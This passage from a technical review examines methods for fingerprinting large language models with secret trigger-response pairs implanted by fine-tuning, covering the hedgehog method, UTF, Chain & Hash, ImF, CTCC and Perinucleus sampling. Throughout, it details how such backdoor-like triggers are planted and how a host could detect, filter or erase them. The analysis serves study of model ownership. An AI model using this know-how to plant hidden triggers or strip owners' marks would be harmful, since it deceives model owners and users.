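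With full fine-tuning, the secret string worked hardly better than the word FINGERPRINT alone. Both did better than the rare word and the common words, which fits the idea that an instruction ties the trigger to the response more firmly, but neither came close to 100%. The string made a clear difference only with the adapter, which also leaves out most of what the host has trained. The perfect score in the last row is therefore weak evidence that a model served through an API would still respond to its triggers.

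The figures for FINGERPRINT alone are odd. Its ten triggers are identical, so under greedy decoding, the default, a descendant should match on all ten or none, and an average over five descendants should be a multiple of 20%. The reported values include 38% and 74%, which the paper doesn't explain, so the procedure for this row probably differed from the description.

The researchers set a threshold of ten matches out of ten, but did not report how the matches were distributed among the descendants. An average of 40% therefore doesn't show how many descendants an owner would detect.

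A smaller test suggests that the host's choice of dataset can determine whether the watermark survives fine-tuning. The researchers used the adapter to mark LLaMA2 7B with a single trigger-response pair, then fine-tuned it on each of the five datasets. With only one pair, the success rate can only be 0% or 100%.

| Trigger | Alpaca | Alpaca-GPT4 | ShareGPT | NI v2 | Dolly 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
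| "green idea nose" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FINGERPRINT alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Secret string and FINGERPRINT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bare instruction survived two datasets completely and disappeared in the other three, an average of 40%. Dataset size does not fully explain the split, because the ShareGPT set had 15,000 examples, the same as NI v2 and Dolly 2. The full trigger survived every time, so one pair can be enough when the owner has the suspect's weights. The researchers did not report the same test for a black-box check.

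The Chinese phrases and Pokémon names are not essential as secret strings. Two other sets, one made only of random tokens, also kept 100% on LLaMA2 7B with the adapter. Replacing each string with its MD5 hash, a fixed-length code of letters and digits, gave 92%.

### The dialogue template

The researchers rewrote the example as a conversation to make full fine-tuning usable for black-box checks. It opens with a standard description of a helpful AI assistant, adapted from Vicuna's. The user asks the assistant to decrypt a message, gives the secret string and adds a hint that this is a fingerprint message. The assistant replies that, based on its fingerprint, the message is "hedgehog". The researchers also switched the ordinary examples to ones from Evol-Instruct V2, a dataset closer in style to this conversation.

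The secret string is as random as before, but the new format is easier for the model to learn. At the start of training, the loss was often above 3 with the simple template and around 1 with the dialogue. If these are averages per token, as is usual, the typical token probability was at most 5% (e⁻³) with the template and about 37% (e⁻¹) with the dialogue. A lower starting loss means training has less to change, which would explain why the dialogue version did less harm. Some of the difference in loss may come from easily predicted words in the assistant's reply, though, since "hedgehog" itself is no more predictable than before.

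Trials on LLaMA2 7B compared combinations of template, loss and trainable weights. The best was full fine-tuning with the dialogue template and a loss on the response only. One passage in the published text gives the simple template instead, but the appendix and figure both give the dialogue template. Implanting the pairs with LoRA reduced the score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, less than full fine-tuning did, but further fine-tuning then erased the pairs more easily.

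The researchers applied the best combination to four models and fine-tuned each on three datasets. The table shows the success rate with greedy decoding, followed by the average of ten runs with sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

| Model | Alpaca-GPT4 | ShareGPT | Dolly 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 100%, 97.5% | 100%, 96.3% | 100%, 91.3% |
| LLaMA2 13B | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
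| Mistral 7B | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 96.3% |
| Amber 7B | 75%, 87.5% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

This is a large improvement on the 32% to 44% from the simple template, and it requires only the suspect model's text output. The researchers recommend this version for a host who offers only an API. The test covers 12 descendants, compared with 51 in the main test, and leaves out two of the five instruction datasets.

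The researchers probably used eight pairs here, because all the percentages in the table are possible with eight, while 75% is impossible with ten. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used eight triggers when they re-tested the method in *The Shape of Ownership*, and they counted a single match as proof of ownership.

If there were eight pairs, two of Amber's triggers failed under greedy decoding after fine-tuning on Alpaca-GPT4. Sampling raised the success rate to 87.5%, or 70 matches in 80 attempts. The six working triggers can account for at most 60 of these matches, so the two that failed must have produced the response in at least 10 of their 20 attempts. Fine-tuning had weakened their link to the response without removing it, and an owner who tried these triggers several times would have detected it.

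The host's training method mattered less than the owner's. All 12 descendants kept 100% of the pairs when the host used LoRA or LLaMA-Adapter, a similar lightweight method, compared with an average of 97.9% after full fine-tuning. LoRA is therefore a weak tool for both implanting and removing these pairs.

All of these tests kept the trigger in the format the model had learned. A host can change that format by replacing the standard description with its own system prompt, the hidden instructions before each question. Later watermarks were designed to solve this problem.

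### Inputs that resemble the trigger

Ideally, a marked model gives the response only to the exact triggers. None of the 12 descendants gave it to ordinary questions. When inputs merely resembled the triggers, Mistral and Amber never gave the response, but LLaMA2 7B gave it to 19.6% of them after fine-tuning on Dolly 2, and LLaMA2 13B to 35.7%. After fine-tuning on Alpaca-GPT4, neither LLaMA2 model gave it to any of these inputs.

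The two LLaMA2 models had apparently learned both the individual strings and a general rule to answer "hedgehog" to any garbled string with a fingerprint request. Such a rule is easy to learn when every trigger has the same form and the same response.

The researchers argue that a host is still unlikely to guess a trigger because the strings are random, but a host who knows the published template doesn't need the exact string. If each similar input works 35.7% of the time, independently of the others, five attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one "hedgehog". The host then knows the model carries a watermark and can filter out similar inputs or train the model to stop giving the response.

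A general rule also weakens the evidence in a dispute. If two owners both follow the published recipe, including its choice of response, one owner's triggers would resemble the other's. At the 35.7% rate for similar inputs, eight of one owner's triggers would produce about three matches on average in the other's model. That would be enough to accuse an innocent developer if the test requires only one or two matches. Owners can reduce this risk by choosing their own response and by testing their triggers on models that others have marked in the same way.

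Another remedy is to include counter-examples in the training data. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes a version of the method that also trains the model on other random strings with the same hint, to which it learns to respond with an apology that this is a random message. This should force the model to distinguish the real strings from similar ones.

The adapter was less prone to false activation. No input of any kind produced the response without the private matrices, and 9.2% of similar inputs did with them.

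### The cost to ordinary performance

With the dialogue template and a loss computed only on the response, full fine-tuning did not lower average scores. The researchers compared each of the four models before and after marking on 24 tasks, with zero, one or five solved examples in the prompt. The average score rose in all 12 comparisons, by 0.02 to 1.6 points. For example, LLaMA2 7B rose from 52.7 to 53.4 without solved examples.

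A watermark has no obvious way to improve a model's reading comprehension. The researchers suggest that the ordinary instructions in the training data improved the models' ability to follow instructions. If so, this gain could hide a small loss from the watermark. A fairer comparison would use a model trained on the ordinary examples alone, but the reported results do not include one.

The adapter left task scores almost unchanged, and for both sizes of LLaMA2 every score stayed the same to two decimal places. This is excellent for harmlessness, but it also suggests that training barely changed the released embeddings. If so, most of the link between trigger and response lies in the private matrices, and the check mainly shows that a suspect model's embeddings resemble those of LLaMA2, whether marked or not. Applying A and B to the original, unmarked embeddings would settle the question,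 but the researchers don't report doing this.

### Several owners, one model

A host who fine-tunes a marked model may want to mark the result too. The researchers tested this on LLaMA2 7B with the adapter. They implanted three sets of triggers in turn, fine-tuning the model on a different dataset after each. All three sets kept a 100% success rate, even though they used the same response and similar strings. The researchers compare this to the MIT licence, which lets people build on a program and relicense it as long as they keep the original notice.

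The drawback is that the matches don't show which claimant came first. In Adi and colleagues' image classifiers, retraining favoured the original owner, but here every claimant's triggers work equally well.

The adapter makes false claims easier in another way. An accuser can train a new pair of matrices on someone else's released model until it answers "hedgehog", then claim to have marked the model long ago. Because the matrices are private, nobody else can tell when the accuser made them. Reusing an old adapter on an unrelated model should not work, and LLaMA2's adapter failed on GPT-J in the paper's test. That was an easy test because the two models divide text into different tokens. An independently trained model with LLaMA's architecture, such as Amber, would have been a harder one.

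To prevent false claims, the researchers propose that owners register their triggers and adapter weights with a trusted third party when they release a model. The registry would also have to reject triggers so generic that many models give the expected response to them. The researchers admit that a fair registry may be harder to set up than the check itself, and that a leak would let hosts search for the triggers. Published hash codes, as in the scheme of Adi and colleagues, could prove the date of a claim without this risk, because the owner would reveal the triggers and weights only in a dispute.

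## 2024 to 2025: choosing triggers and responses that hold together

The hedgehog watermark worked well while the host kept its fixed format, but some models also output "hedgehog" for strings that only resembled a trigger. Four later methods still fine-tune the model on secret trigger-response pairs but change the contents of the pairs. They differ in how natural the trigger looks, whether the response makes sense as a reply, and how freely the owner can choose the response.

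### Tokens the model has hardly seen

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, builds its vocabulary by merging pieces that often occur together in a sample of text. Developers usually train the model on different text, so some tokens that are common in the tokenizer's sample are almost absent from the model's training data. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, includes "TheNitrome", a piece of the username "TheNitromeFan". *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls such tokens under-trained and describes several ways to find them.

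One way uses the model's output layer, which holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary. At each training step, the model learns to lower the scores of all tokens except the correct one. A token that is never correct only gets pushed down, so the vectors of such tokens all drift in the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, and compare every other token with that average:

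$$1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u}{\|E_i\|\,\|u\|}$$

Here E_i is the output vector of token i and u is the average output vector of the unused tokens. A small value suggests that the token rarely appeared in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo take the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary as candidates, prompt the model to repeat each one, and confirm those it gives a probability below 1%. They confirmed 20 of 639 candidates in Llama2 7B and 800 of 5,117 in Gemma 7B.

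In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a watermark from these tokens. The trigger is 11 to 15 of them, chosen at random, and the response is five more. The owner trains the model on many copies of this single pair for 30 epochs (passes through the data). To select the tokens, Cai and colleagues compare output vectors in a similar way, but they skip the repetition test and treat the whole 2% as under-trained. As a result, most of their tokens in Llama2 7B are probably uncommon ones that the model can still produce.

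A host's data will seldom contain these tokens, as with the rare trigger word of Kurita and colleagues, so further fine-tuning should leave their input vectors almost as the owner set them. This protects the trigger better than the response, because output vectors change at every step, and the host's training keeps making the five response tokens less likely. The layers between input and output change as well. Some models, including Gemma, use the same vectors for input and output, so the trigger's vectors are also exposed to these changes.

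In Cai and colleagues' tests, Llama2-7B-Chat still gave the watermark response after fine-tuning on each of four datasets, the largest with 200,000 multilingual examples. They report the same for Vicuna and AmberChat, without figures, and give no result for Gemma. They say the other triggers they tried, including strings of ordinary random tokens, also persisted well, so the watermark's persistence may not depend on rare tokens.

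The reported 76% cut in training time comes from leaving out the ordinary instructions that the hedgehog method mixes in. It has little to do with using under-trained tokens, since ordinary random tokens took exactly as long. The 76% figure is for Llama2-7B-Chat, which took 6 minutes to watermark, compared with 25 minutes in Cai and colleagues' run of the hedgehog method. The saving was 80% for Vicuna and 48% for Gemma.

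The choice of tokens affected false activation much more clearly. Cai and colleagues gave each marked model 500 random strings, and the table shows how many triggered the secret response.

| Model | Hedgehog method | Random tokens | Under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 65.6% | 92.6% | 5.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83.4% | did not learn the pair | 2.8% |
| AmberChat | 24.8% | 40.0% | 0% |
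| Gemma 7B | 0% | did not learn the pair | 0% |

A model trained on only one trigger-response pair can easily learn to give the same response to any odd string. Under-trained tokens apparently make the trigger distinctive enough to prevent most of these false matches. But the test strings came from the whole vocabulary, while a host who knew the method would build guesses from the under-trained tokens alone. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the method makes such a search easier.

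The host could also use a simpler defence, which is to strip under-trained tokens from inputs. Land and Bartolo suggest that services could do this with their detection tools, because these tokens can make a model misbehave. The trigger would then never reach the model, and ordinary users would hardly notice the filtering.

### A hash chooses the response

An owner who can pick any response can also be accused of having picked it after seeing what the model says. Chain & Hash, which Russinovich and Salem first described in 2024, removes part of this freedom. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 short responses, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question, the owner joins the question, the full set of questions and the full list into one text and computes its SHA-256 hash, which changes unpredictably with any change to the text. The last byte of the hash, a number from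 0 to 255, picks the response:

$$j_i = \text{SHA-256}(q_i \,\|\, Q \,\|\, R) \bmod 256$$

The double bar joins texts end to end, q_i is the question, Q is the set of questions, and R is the list of responses. The linked questions form a chain.

Suppose an owner writes three questions, about a sand mandala at low tide, an abandoned amusement park and the weather on Jupiter. If the three hashes end in 17, 203 and 88, the owner trains the model to answer with the responses at those positions in the list. Each hash includes all three questions, so changing one word in the question about Jupiter changes all three endings, perhaps to 140, 9 and 61, and nobody can adjust one pair without affecting the others.

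Russinovich and colleagues use both random questions, which are strings of ten tokens drawn from the vocabulary, and natural questions, which make sense but are very unlikely to come up in normal use. A host can filter out random strings more easily, especially in a service that only accepts English, so natural questions suit specialised models better.

### What the hash proves

The hash makes it very hard to invent a complete chain for a model that wasn't trained on that chain. A forger would need ten questions that the model already answers as the hashes require. If each answer matches with probability 1/256, all ten match with a probability of about 10⁻²⁴ per attempt. Russinovich and colleagues base their security argument on this figure.

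Their decision rule, however, requires only two matches out of ten, and the claimant supplies both the questions and the list. A forger could choose ten questions with predictable one-word answers, include those answers in the list, and shuffle the list repeatedly. Each shuffle produces new hashes but leaves the model's answers unchanged. By the binomial formula with q = 1/256, about one shuffle in 1,500 gives two or more matches, and an ordinary computer can try that many in seconds.

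A judge could prevent this by also testing the claimant's own release. An owner who really trained the chain into that release should get nearly ten matches on it. The lower threshold allows for copies that someone has altered.

The forger could respond by training a chain into a copy of someone else's model and releasing it. That chain would be valid, and no one could tell from the hash that it came second. Russinovich and colleagues settle such disputes by publication date. Suppose developer A publishes a model, B fine-tunes and releases it, and C does the same with B's version. Both A and B could show a working watermark in C's model. But A's watermark also works in B's model, while B's does not work in A's, which establishes that A published first.

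This works for models their developers have published. If someone leaks a private model, there may be no earlier public version to test, so the owner would need other evidence of the date, such as the published hash codes of Adi and colleagues.

According to *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, timestamps can expose a forged watermark that someone has added to an existing model. But they do not stop an accuser from registering inputs that work on many independent models and later accusing the developer of one of them, an attack that *FIT-Print* (2025) also describes.

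Chain & Hash offers limited protection against this. An accuser could use questions that most models answer identically, such as "What is the capital of France?", and shuffle the list until two of the expected answers match the ones models usually give. Many unrelated models would then give those two answers. A judge who ran the questions on such models would notice the trick.

*iSeal* (2025) instead generates the watermark with a separate encoder that starts from the owner's private key. People who copy the model do not have the encoder, so they should not be able to reproduce the watermark. Someone who fine-tunes the model can still add a new watermark and claim the altered version. Again, the argument that they cannot claim the original depends on their being unable to change the version already released.

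### Training for changed inputs

In early trials, Chain & Hash worked well until the host added a system prompt, such as "begin every reply with 'ANSWER:'". Russinovich and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write a varied set of system prompts and combined them with each secret question, keeping the response the same. The model learns to give that response regardless of the system prompt.

Base models have not yet learned to follow instructions, and the host's later training will determine their prompt format. The researchers trained these models with the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Phi-3 formats so that the response would not depend on any one format.

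They also put two to five random tokens before and after each question, a technique they call random padding. Because these tokens keep changing, the model has to link the response to the question itself. They report that this greatly improved persistence.

A model trained only on such examples may start to ignore system prompts altogether. The training data therefore includes ordinary questions, some of them close to the secret ones in subject, with the original model's own answers. On these questions, the researchers penalise changes from the original model's predictions. The total loss is

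$$L = L_{\text{pairs}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is the usual loss on the responses. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. For example, if the original model gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the marked model gives each 0.5, the divergence, weighted by the original's probabilities, is

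$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19$$

Russinovich and colleagues calculate it over the top five candidate tokens at each position in the answer. The model gets much more information from these than from a single correct token, because it also learns how likely the alternatives should remain. They set λ to 1.

### Pirates and weather forecasts

The researchers tested seven system prompts, including ones that told the model to talk like a pirate or to answer only questions about the weather. Without varied prompts in training, those two made the watermark fail completely in all the models tested. After training with varied prompts, the probability of the response stayed above 99% under every prompt for random questions and averaged 82.8% for natural questions.

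The paper measures how easily an owner can detect the watermark by the number of trials needed for a 99% chance of at least two different matches. A trial must mean one pass through all ten questions, because many models needed only one trial and a single question can't produce two different matches. Random questions needed one pass in every combination of model and system prompt. Natural questions needed between one and five passes in 20 of the 21 combinations, and 21 passes for Phi-3 with a system prompt to talk like a pirate.

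The hedgehog method did much worse when Russinovich and colleagues used its published code to implant ten pairs in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The watermark worked well with no system prompt and with "You are a helpful AI assistant", which resembles the description in the method's dialogue template. When they also told the model to be courteous, the probability of the response fell below 4%, and with the other prompts it fell below 0.01%. The high persistence in the original tests therefore depended on the host keeping a familiar prompt.

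A 2025 method by Nasery and colleagues for implanting thousands of trigger-response pairs was also sensitive to the system prompt. Its success rate was 100% with the helpful-assistant prompt but below 10% with prompts such as the pirate one. Training in the model's chat format raised the lower rate to about 90%, but the model then stopped reliably following system prompts on ordinary questions. It is hard to make a model ignore its system prompt only for the secret triggers.

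Paraphrasing also weakens the watermark. When GPT-4o paraphrased every question before it reached the marked model, detection fell from 99% to 79%. Paraphrasing the model's answers left only two matches out of ten, just enough for a claim. A host would have to pay for the paraphrasing on every query. Russinovich and colleagues also point out that anyone with a paraphraser that good might use it in place of the stolen model.

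### Chain & Hash after further fine-tuning

To test whether the watermarks survived further training, the researchers fine-tuned two watermarked models for three epochs per dataset. They trained Llama-3-8B, a base model, first on Alpaca to teach it to follow instructions and then on ChatDoc, a set of medical conversations. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct only on ChatDoc. The table gives the number of trials required.

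| Model and host's data | Questions | No system prompt | Seven system prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | Random | 1 | 1–2 |
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca then ChatDoc | Random | 2 | 3–6 |
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | Natural | 2 | 1–270 |
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca then ChatDoc | Natural | 3 | 3–35 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ChatDoc | Random | 25 | 1–8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ChatDoc | Natural | 1 | 1–2 |

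Random questions usually lasted better in the base model, perhaps because fine-tuning data contains nothing like them. In the Instruct model they did worse, needing up to 25 passes, compared with two for natural questions. Russinovich and colleagues cite these two figures as an example of random questions being more robust, which must be a mistake. They do not explain why the worst result came without a system prompt. ChatDoc training may also have omitted the system prompt, which would have weakened the response most in that format.

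The researchers also say that ChatDoc training after Alpaca often maintained or strengthened the watermark. In their results, the number of trials rose in 15 of the 16 combinations of question type and system prompt, but fell from 270 to 24 for natural questions with the "ANSWER:" prompt.

The number of required trials can make a weak watermark look usable. If all ten triggers are equally strong, one pass through them is enough when each works at least half the time. Needing 25 passes implies a success rate of about 3% per attempt, and needing 270 implies about 0.3%. Repeated passes also give an unmarked model more chances to match. Before it was watermarked, Llama-3-8B gave the expected responses to natural questions with a probability of 0.00048. At that rate, it would pass a 270-pass check about 35% of the time, so a match would be very weak evidence of a watermark.

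The 25 passes for random questions are much better evidence. The highest chance probability for these questions among the four unmarked models was 0.000016, which gives a false positive rate of about one in 140,000 even after 25 passes. Random questions can therefore still be useful once the response has become quite weak, if the host allows enough queries.

In the base model tests, the owner also had the advantage of adjusting the prompt format to suit the fine-tuned model, which an ordinary API may not allow.

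### Cost and multiple copies

On a machine with eight A100 processors, marking took from 8 minutes for Llama-3-8B to 611 minutes for one run of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with random questions. Two other runs with the same setup took 523 and 71 minutes. Times can vary this much because training continues until every pair reaches the required probability. Even the shortest run used far more computation than the hedgehog method, which needs less than a minute on one A100.

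Most benchmark scores changed by less than 2% of their original value. Some mathematics scores fell more, including a 6.2% drop for Llama-3-8B with natural questions. The same model's instruction-following score rose by 17% with natural questions and 47% with random ones, probably because a base model benefits from practice with so many system prompts.

With random questions, six system prompts worked as well as the full set on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but natural questions required more than six. The method also works on LoRA adapters, so a developer can watermark a small add-on to someone else's model. Detecting the watermark in these adapters took at most two passes.

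If an owner gives each customer a separately marked copy, two customers could also hide their watermarks by comparing the copies' outputs and rejecting any answer on which the copies disagree. Russinovich and colleagues propose that every two copies share at least two trigger-response pairs that no other copies have. For N copies this requires N(N − 1) pairs, so ten copies need 90 and a hundred need 9,900.

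### A response that answers the question

Chain & Hash uses ordinary phrases as responses because, as Russinovich and colleagues note, a host could generate thousands of texts from a stolen model and filter out any rare phrase that keeps appearing. But an ordinary phrase may still not fit its trigger. For example, "Absolutely" is an odd reply to a question about a sand mandala. In *ImF*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue that this mismatch makes a watermark easier to suppress, and they designed pairs in which the response is a plausible answer.

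The owner first creates the response using steganography, which hides a message in something that looks innocent. They turn their identity into a string of bits and have a language model write a short text. At each step, the method divides the possible next tokens into groups with roughly equal total probability, and the hidden bits determine which group to use. With four groups, for example, the bits 10 select the third. The model then picks a token from that group by its usual probabilities. If one token has a probability above 50%, the method hides no bits at that step. The result reads like ordinary text because the token choices follow nearly the same probabilities as normal writing.

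The owner then asks a language model to write a question that the text would answer, with step-by-step instructions on its content. One trigger is a prompt for a summary of about ten words on discussions in scientific journals, covering fossil fuels, coral bleaching and a request for anonymity. The response is "Journals discussed 2014-2015 environmental issues, fossil fuels, bleaching, and anonymity". Before training, the owner checks that the model does not already give this answer and revises the question if the model's answer is too close. A person has to check each pair, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge makes the method laborious.

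The training set contains ten such pairs and 50 ordinary dialogues. Wu and colleagues tested the method on 15 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. With full fine-tuning, every model learned all ten pairs. After further fine-tuning on Alpaca, the success rate averaged 92% and ranged from 70% to 100%, compared with 98% for the hedgehog method in the same test.

*ImF*'s advantage appears when the host adds a hostile system prompt. Wu and colleagues wrote one instructing the model to look for signs of a watermark query and, if it finds none, to reason its way to a relevant answer. The hedgehog method fell to 0% on all 15 models, which is unsurprising because its triggers contain the word FINGERPRINT. *ImF* stayed at 100%, or 90% when the host had also fine-tuned the model on Alpaca.

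Chain & Hash also kept 99% under that prompt before further fine-tuning, although its responses do not answer the questions, so a natural response was not essential for resisting it. Wu and colleagues tested a simplified version of Chain & Hash, apparently without padding or varied system prompts, since they trained every method on ten pairs and 50 dialogues. The gap was larger when they implanted the pairs with LoRA. The hostile prompt then reduced *ImF* from 91% to 76% and Chain & Hash from 57% to 25%. A sensible link between question and answer seems to help most when training has only weakly connected them.

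The step-by-step wording also made the pairs easier to learn. Without it, the average success rate after full fine-tuning was 82%, even before any attack. Most marked models kept all the pairs when their weights were averaged with those of the unmarked originals, but LLaMA3.2-3B and Mistral 7B lost every one.

Wu and colleagues measured harmlessness on eight of the models. The average score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 25% to 28%, while the score on WinoGrande, a commonsense test, fell from 63.5% to 62.4%. LLaMA2 7B's WinoGrande score fell more, by 5.6 points.

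The benefit of the hidden bits is less clear. The experiments count matching responses but do not extract the owner's identity from them. In a dispute, a response that spells out a name would make the ownership claim look less arbitrary, but a later owner could hide their own name in the same way. As with Chain & Hash, someone still has to establish who came first.

### A contradiction as the trigger

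In all these methods, a host who discovers a trigger can block it. *CTCC* (2025) replaces the fixed list of triggers with a rule. The model gives a secret response when a message contradicts something the user said earlier in the conversation. For example, the user first writes "I don't like drinking water" and then "I drank three bottles of water today". Each message is harmless alone. If some contradictions become public, the owner can write new ones.

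Teaching a rule takes more data than teaching ten fixed pairs. The owner needs 500 conversations that contain a contradiction, all ending in the same response, and 500 that begin the same way but stay consistent. The second group prevents the model from giving that response to the opening message alone. Another 1,000 ordinary conversations preserve the model's normal behaviour. LoRA training on all 2,000 examples takes about an hour on a single RTX 4090D, a desktop graphics card.

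The developers tested the watermarked LLaMA2 7B, Mistral 7B and LLaMA3 8B models on 48 contradictions from the training data and 47 new ones. All three gave the response every time, so they had learned something more general than the training examples. The developers then fine-tuned each model with LoRA on three datasets. The table shows how many contradictions still triggered the response.

| Host's data | Triggers | LLaMA2 7B | Mistral 7B | LLaMA3 8B |
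|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 52,000 examples | Seen in training | 20 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| | New | 19 of 47 | 47 of 47 | 47 of 47 |
| ShareGPT, 6,000 examples | Seen in training | 48 of 48 | 44 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| | New | 38 of 47 | 30 of 47 | 41 of 47 |
| Dolly, 15,000 examples | Seen in training | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| | New | 44 of 47 | 47 of 47 | 47 of 47 |

The rule survived further fine-tuning well in most cases, but LLaMA2 fell to 41.1% after training on Alpaca. After training on ShareGPT, the smallest dataset, new contradictions held up less well than familiar ones. An owner who replaces leaked triggers can therefore expect the new ones to work less often than the originals.

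Implanting the rule with full fine-tuning made it much more persistent, and LLaMA2 kept 100% after all three datasets. However, the model's average score on 19 tasks fell from 53.6% to 50.5%, whereas LoRA had raised it slightly to 54.1%. The developers also tried spreading the contradiction across three user messages, but this version was less persistent, with 35% after Alpaca and 70% after Dolly.

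A host would find it hard to filter out these triggers by blocking inputs with high perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Measured with GPT-2, the contradictions had a perplexity of 74, compared with 124 for ordinary Alpaca instructions and 245 for hedgehog triggers. Even when the developers deleted 10% of the characters at random, LLaMA2 still responded to 80% of the triggers.

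The more natural the trigger, the more likely it is that a real user will produce it by accident. People often correct themselves or change their minds in conversation. *CTCC* reports no false activations in 200 natural conversations or 5,000 prompts from Dolly. But Dolly consists of individual questions, which offer little chance for a contradiction between messages, and 200 conversations cannot rule out a rate of 1%. The developers also estimate the chance that an accidental contradiction falls at exactly the right two positions among i messages:

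$$p = \frac{2}{i(i-1)}$$

This gives one in six for four messages. For two messages, the length used in the main tests, it gives 1 and offers no protection.

Using the same response for every trigger is another weakness. A host who suspects this kind of watermark can write a few contradictory conversations and look for an answer that recurs. Blocking that answer in the model's output would disable every trigger, including any the owner has not yet written.

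## 2025: from ten trigger-response pairs to 24,576

An owner who fears running out of triggers can teach the model a rule, as *CTCC* does, or implant so many pairs that losing some hardly matters. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) implanted 24,576 pairs, up from a previous maximum of about 100. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and its scores on general tests barely fell.

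### How owners run out of triggers

Proving a match reveals the trigger, as in the disputes that Adi and colleagues planned for, and a host that learns the trigger can block it or train the model to stop responding to it. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume that each trigger works only once. An owner who has ten pairs and uses them all in one check has none left for the next suspect. With 8,192 pairs, the owner could run 819 checks of ten triggers each, though fewer would be useful if a host's fine-tuning had erased some of the pairs.

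An owner who licenses a model to several hosts also needs more pairs if they want to tell which host leaked it, because each copy must have a different set. Giving 50 hosts ten pairs each takes 500 pairs in total, but each copy holds only ten. Each copy has to hold more if hosts might compare their copies, because the owner can then rely only on pairs that those copies share.

*Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) describes a licensing scheme that depends on single-use triggers. All three researchers also worked on the method for implanting the triggers and belong to Sentient, which wants to run the scheme. A host signs an agreement, pays a deposit and receives a marked copy of the model. For every question from a user, the host must request a signed permission from Sentient's platform, which uses these requests to track usage and charge for it. People called provers pose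 as ordinary users and send the host triggers. If a prover gets the secret response and the host has no permission on file for that question, the host loses the deposit. The number of trigger-response pairs limits how often the provers can check during the life of the licence.

Oh and colleagues also sketch a reusable alternative. The owner secretly divides some of the vocabulary into red and green words and writes English sentences that contain a chosen number of each. The model learns to give one response when the green words outnumber the red and another otherwise. The owner can write new sentences indefinitely, as with the contradictions in *CTCC*. Oh and colleagues say this worked in a test, but they give no figures.

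### A response from just outside the likely ones

Nasery and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write triggers of 16 tokens each. They varied the temperature from 0.5, which gives natural text, to 1,000, which gives near-random tokens, and paired 1,024 triggers of each kind with random responses. Strings of purely random tokens lowered the marked model's test scores the least, natural questions lowered them more, and the half-garbled text in between lowered them the most. Since hosts can filter out random strings, the researchers chose natural triggers and looked for a less damaging response.

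They call their solution Perinucleus sampling. The name plays on nucleus sampling, a common way of generating text in which the model draws only from its most likely next tokens. Perinucleus sampling draws from the tokens that come just after those. Suppose the trigger is the unfinished sentence "The best place to read a book is the", and the original model gives these (invented) probabilities for the next word:

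| Next word | Probability | Running total | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| library | 0.38 | 0.38 | Nucleus |
| beach | 0.22 | 0.60 | Nucleus |
| park | 0.13 | 0.73 | Nucleus |
| couch | 0.09 | 0.82 | Nucleus |
| garden | 0.05 | 0.87 | Candidate |
| train | 0.03 | 0.90 | Candidate |
| bathtub | 0.02 | 0.92 | Candidate |
| attic | 0.01 | 0.93 | Not used |
| all other words | 0.07 | 1.00 | Not used |

The owner sets a threshold t, here 0.8, and goes down the list until the running total reaches it. That happens at "couch", so the first four words form the nucleus. The owner rules them out as responses because an unmarked model would often give them anyway. The owner also sets a width k, here 3, so the next three words are the candidates. The owner then picks one of them at random, say "train", and trains the model to complete the sentence with it.

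Nasery and colleagues used the same settings, t = 0.8 and k = 3, in their main experiments. Their example is a request to name the official language of Germany. The original model outputs "German" and the marked model outputs "Deutsch", which is unusual but still correct.

Because the nucleus contains at least 80% of the probability, the original model gives the chosen response less than 20% of the time. In practice the average was 1.4%. Under greedy decoding the original model never gives it, since the most likely response is always in the nucleus.

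### Why a sensible response does less damage

A language model assigns each token a score and turns the scores into probabilities, with each probability proportional to e raised to the score. To lift a token from probability p to one half while the other scores stay put, training has to raise its score by

$$\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For "train", with p = 0.03, the required rise is about 3.5. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of over 100,000 might have a probability of one in ten million in this sentence, which would require a rise of about 16. The model has to make that large change for one sentence without changing its behaviour on thousands of similar ones, using the same weights for all of them.

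Nasery and colleagues propose roughly this explanation. They did not measure how far the weights moved for each kind of response, but their results fit it. Test scores stayed fairly flat as the threshold t increased, then fell sharply once it passed 0.9 and the responses became very unlikely. Increasing the width k had a similar effect, because a wide band includes more unlikely words. They are inconsistent about where this damage begins, putting the sharp drop above k = 10 in one place and saying in another that values below 100 do little damage.

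In another experiment, two smaller Llama models chose the responses for the 8-billion-parameter model. These responses were less natural for the larger model. Their typical probability was about 0.2% when the 1-billion-parameter model chose them and 0.4% when the 3-billion-parameter model did, compared with 0.6% when the larger model chose its own. (These are geometric means, which are less affected by a few high values than an ordinary average like the 1.4% above.) The test scores were as good as before, but fewer pairs survived later fine-tuning. It is therefore better for the model that will carry the watermark to choose its own responses.

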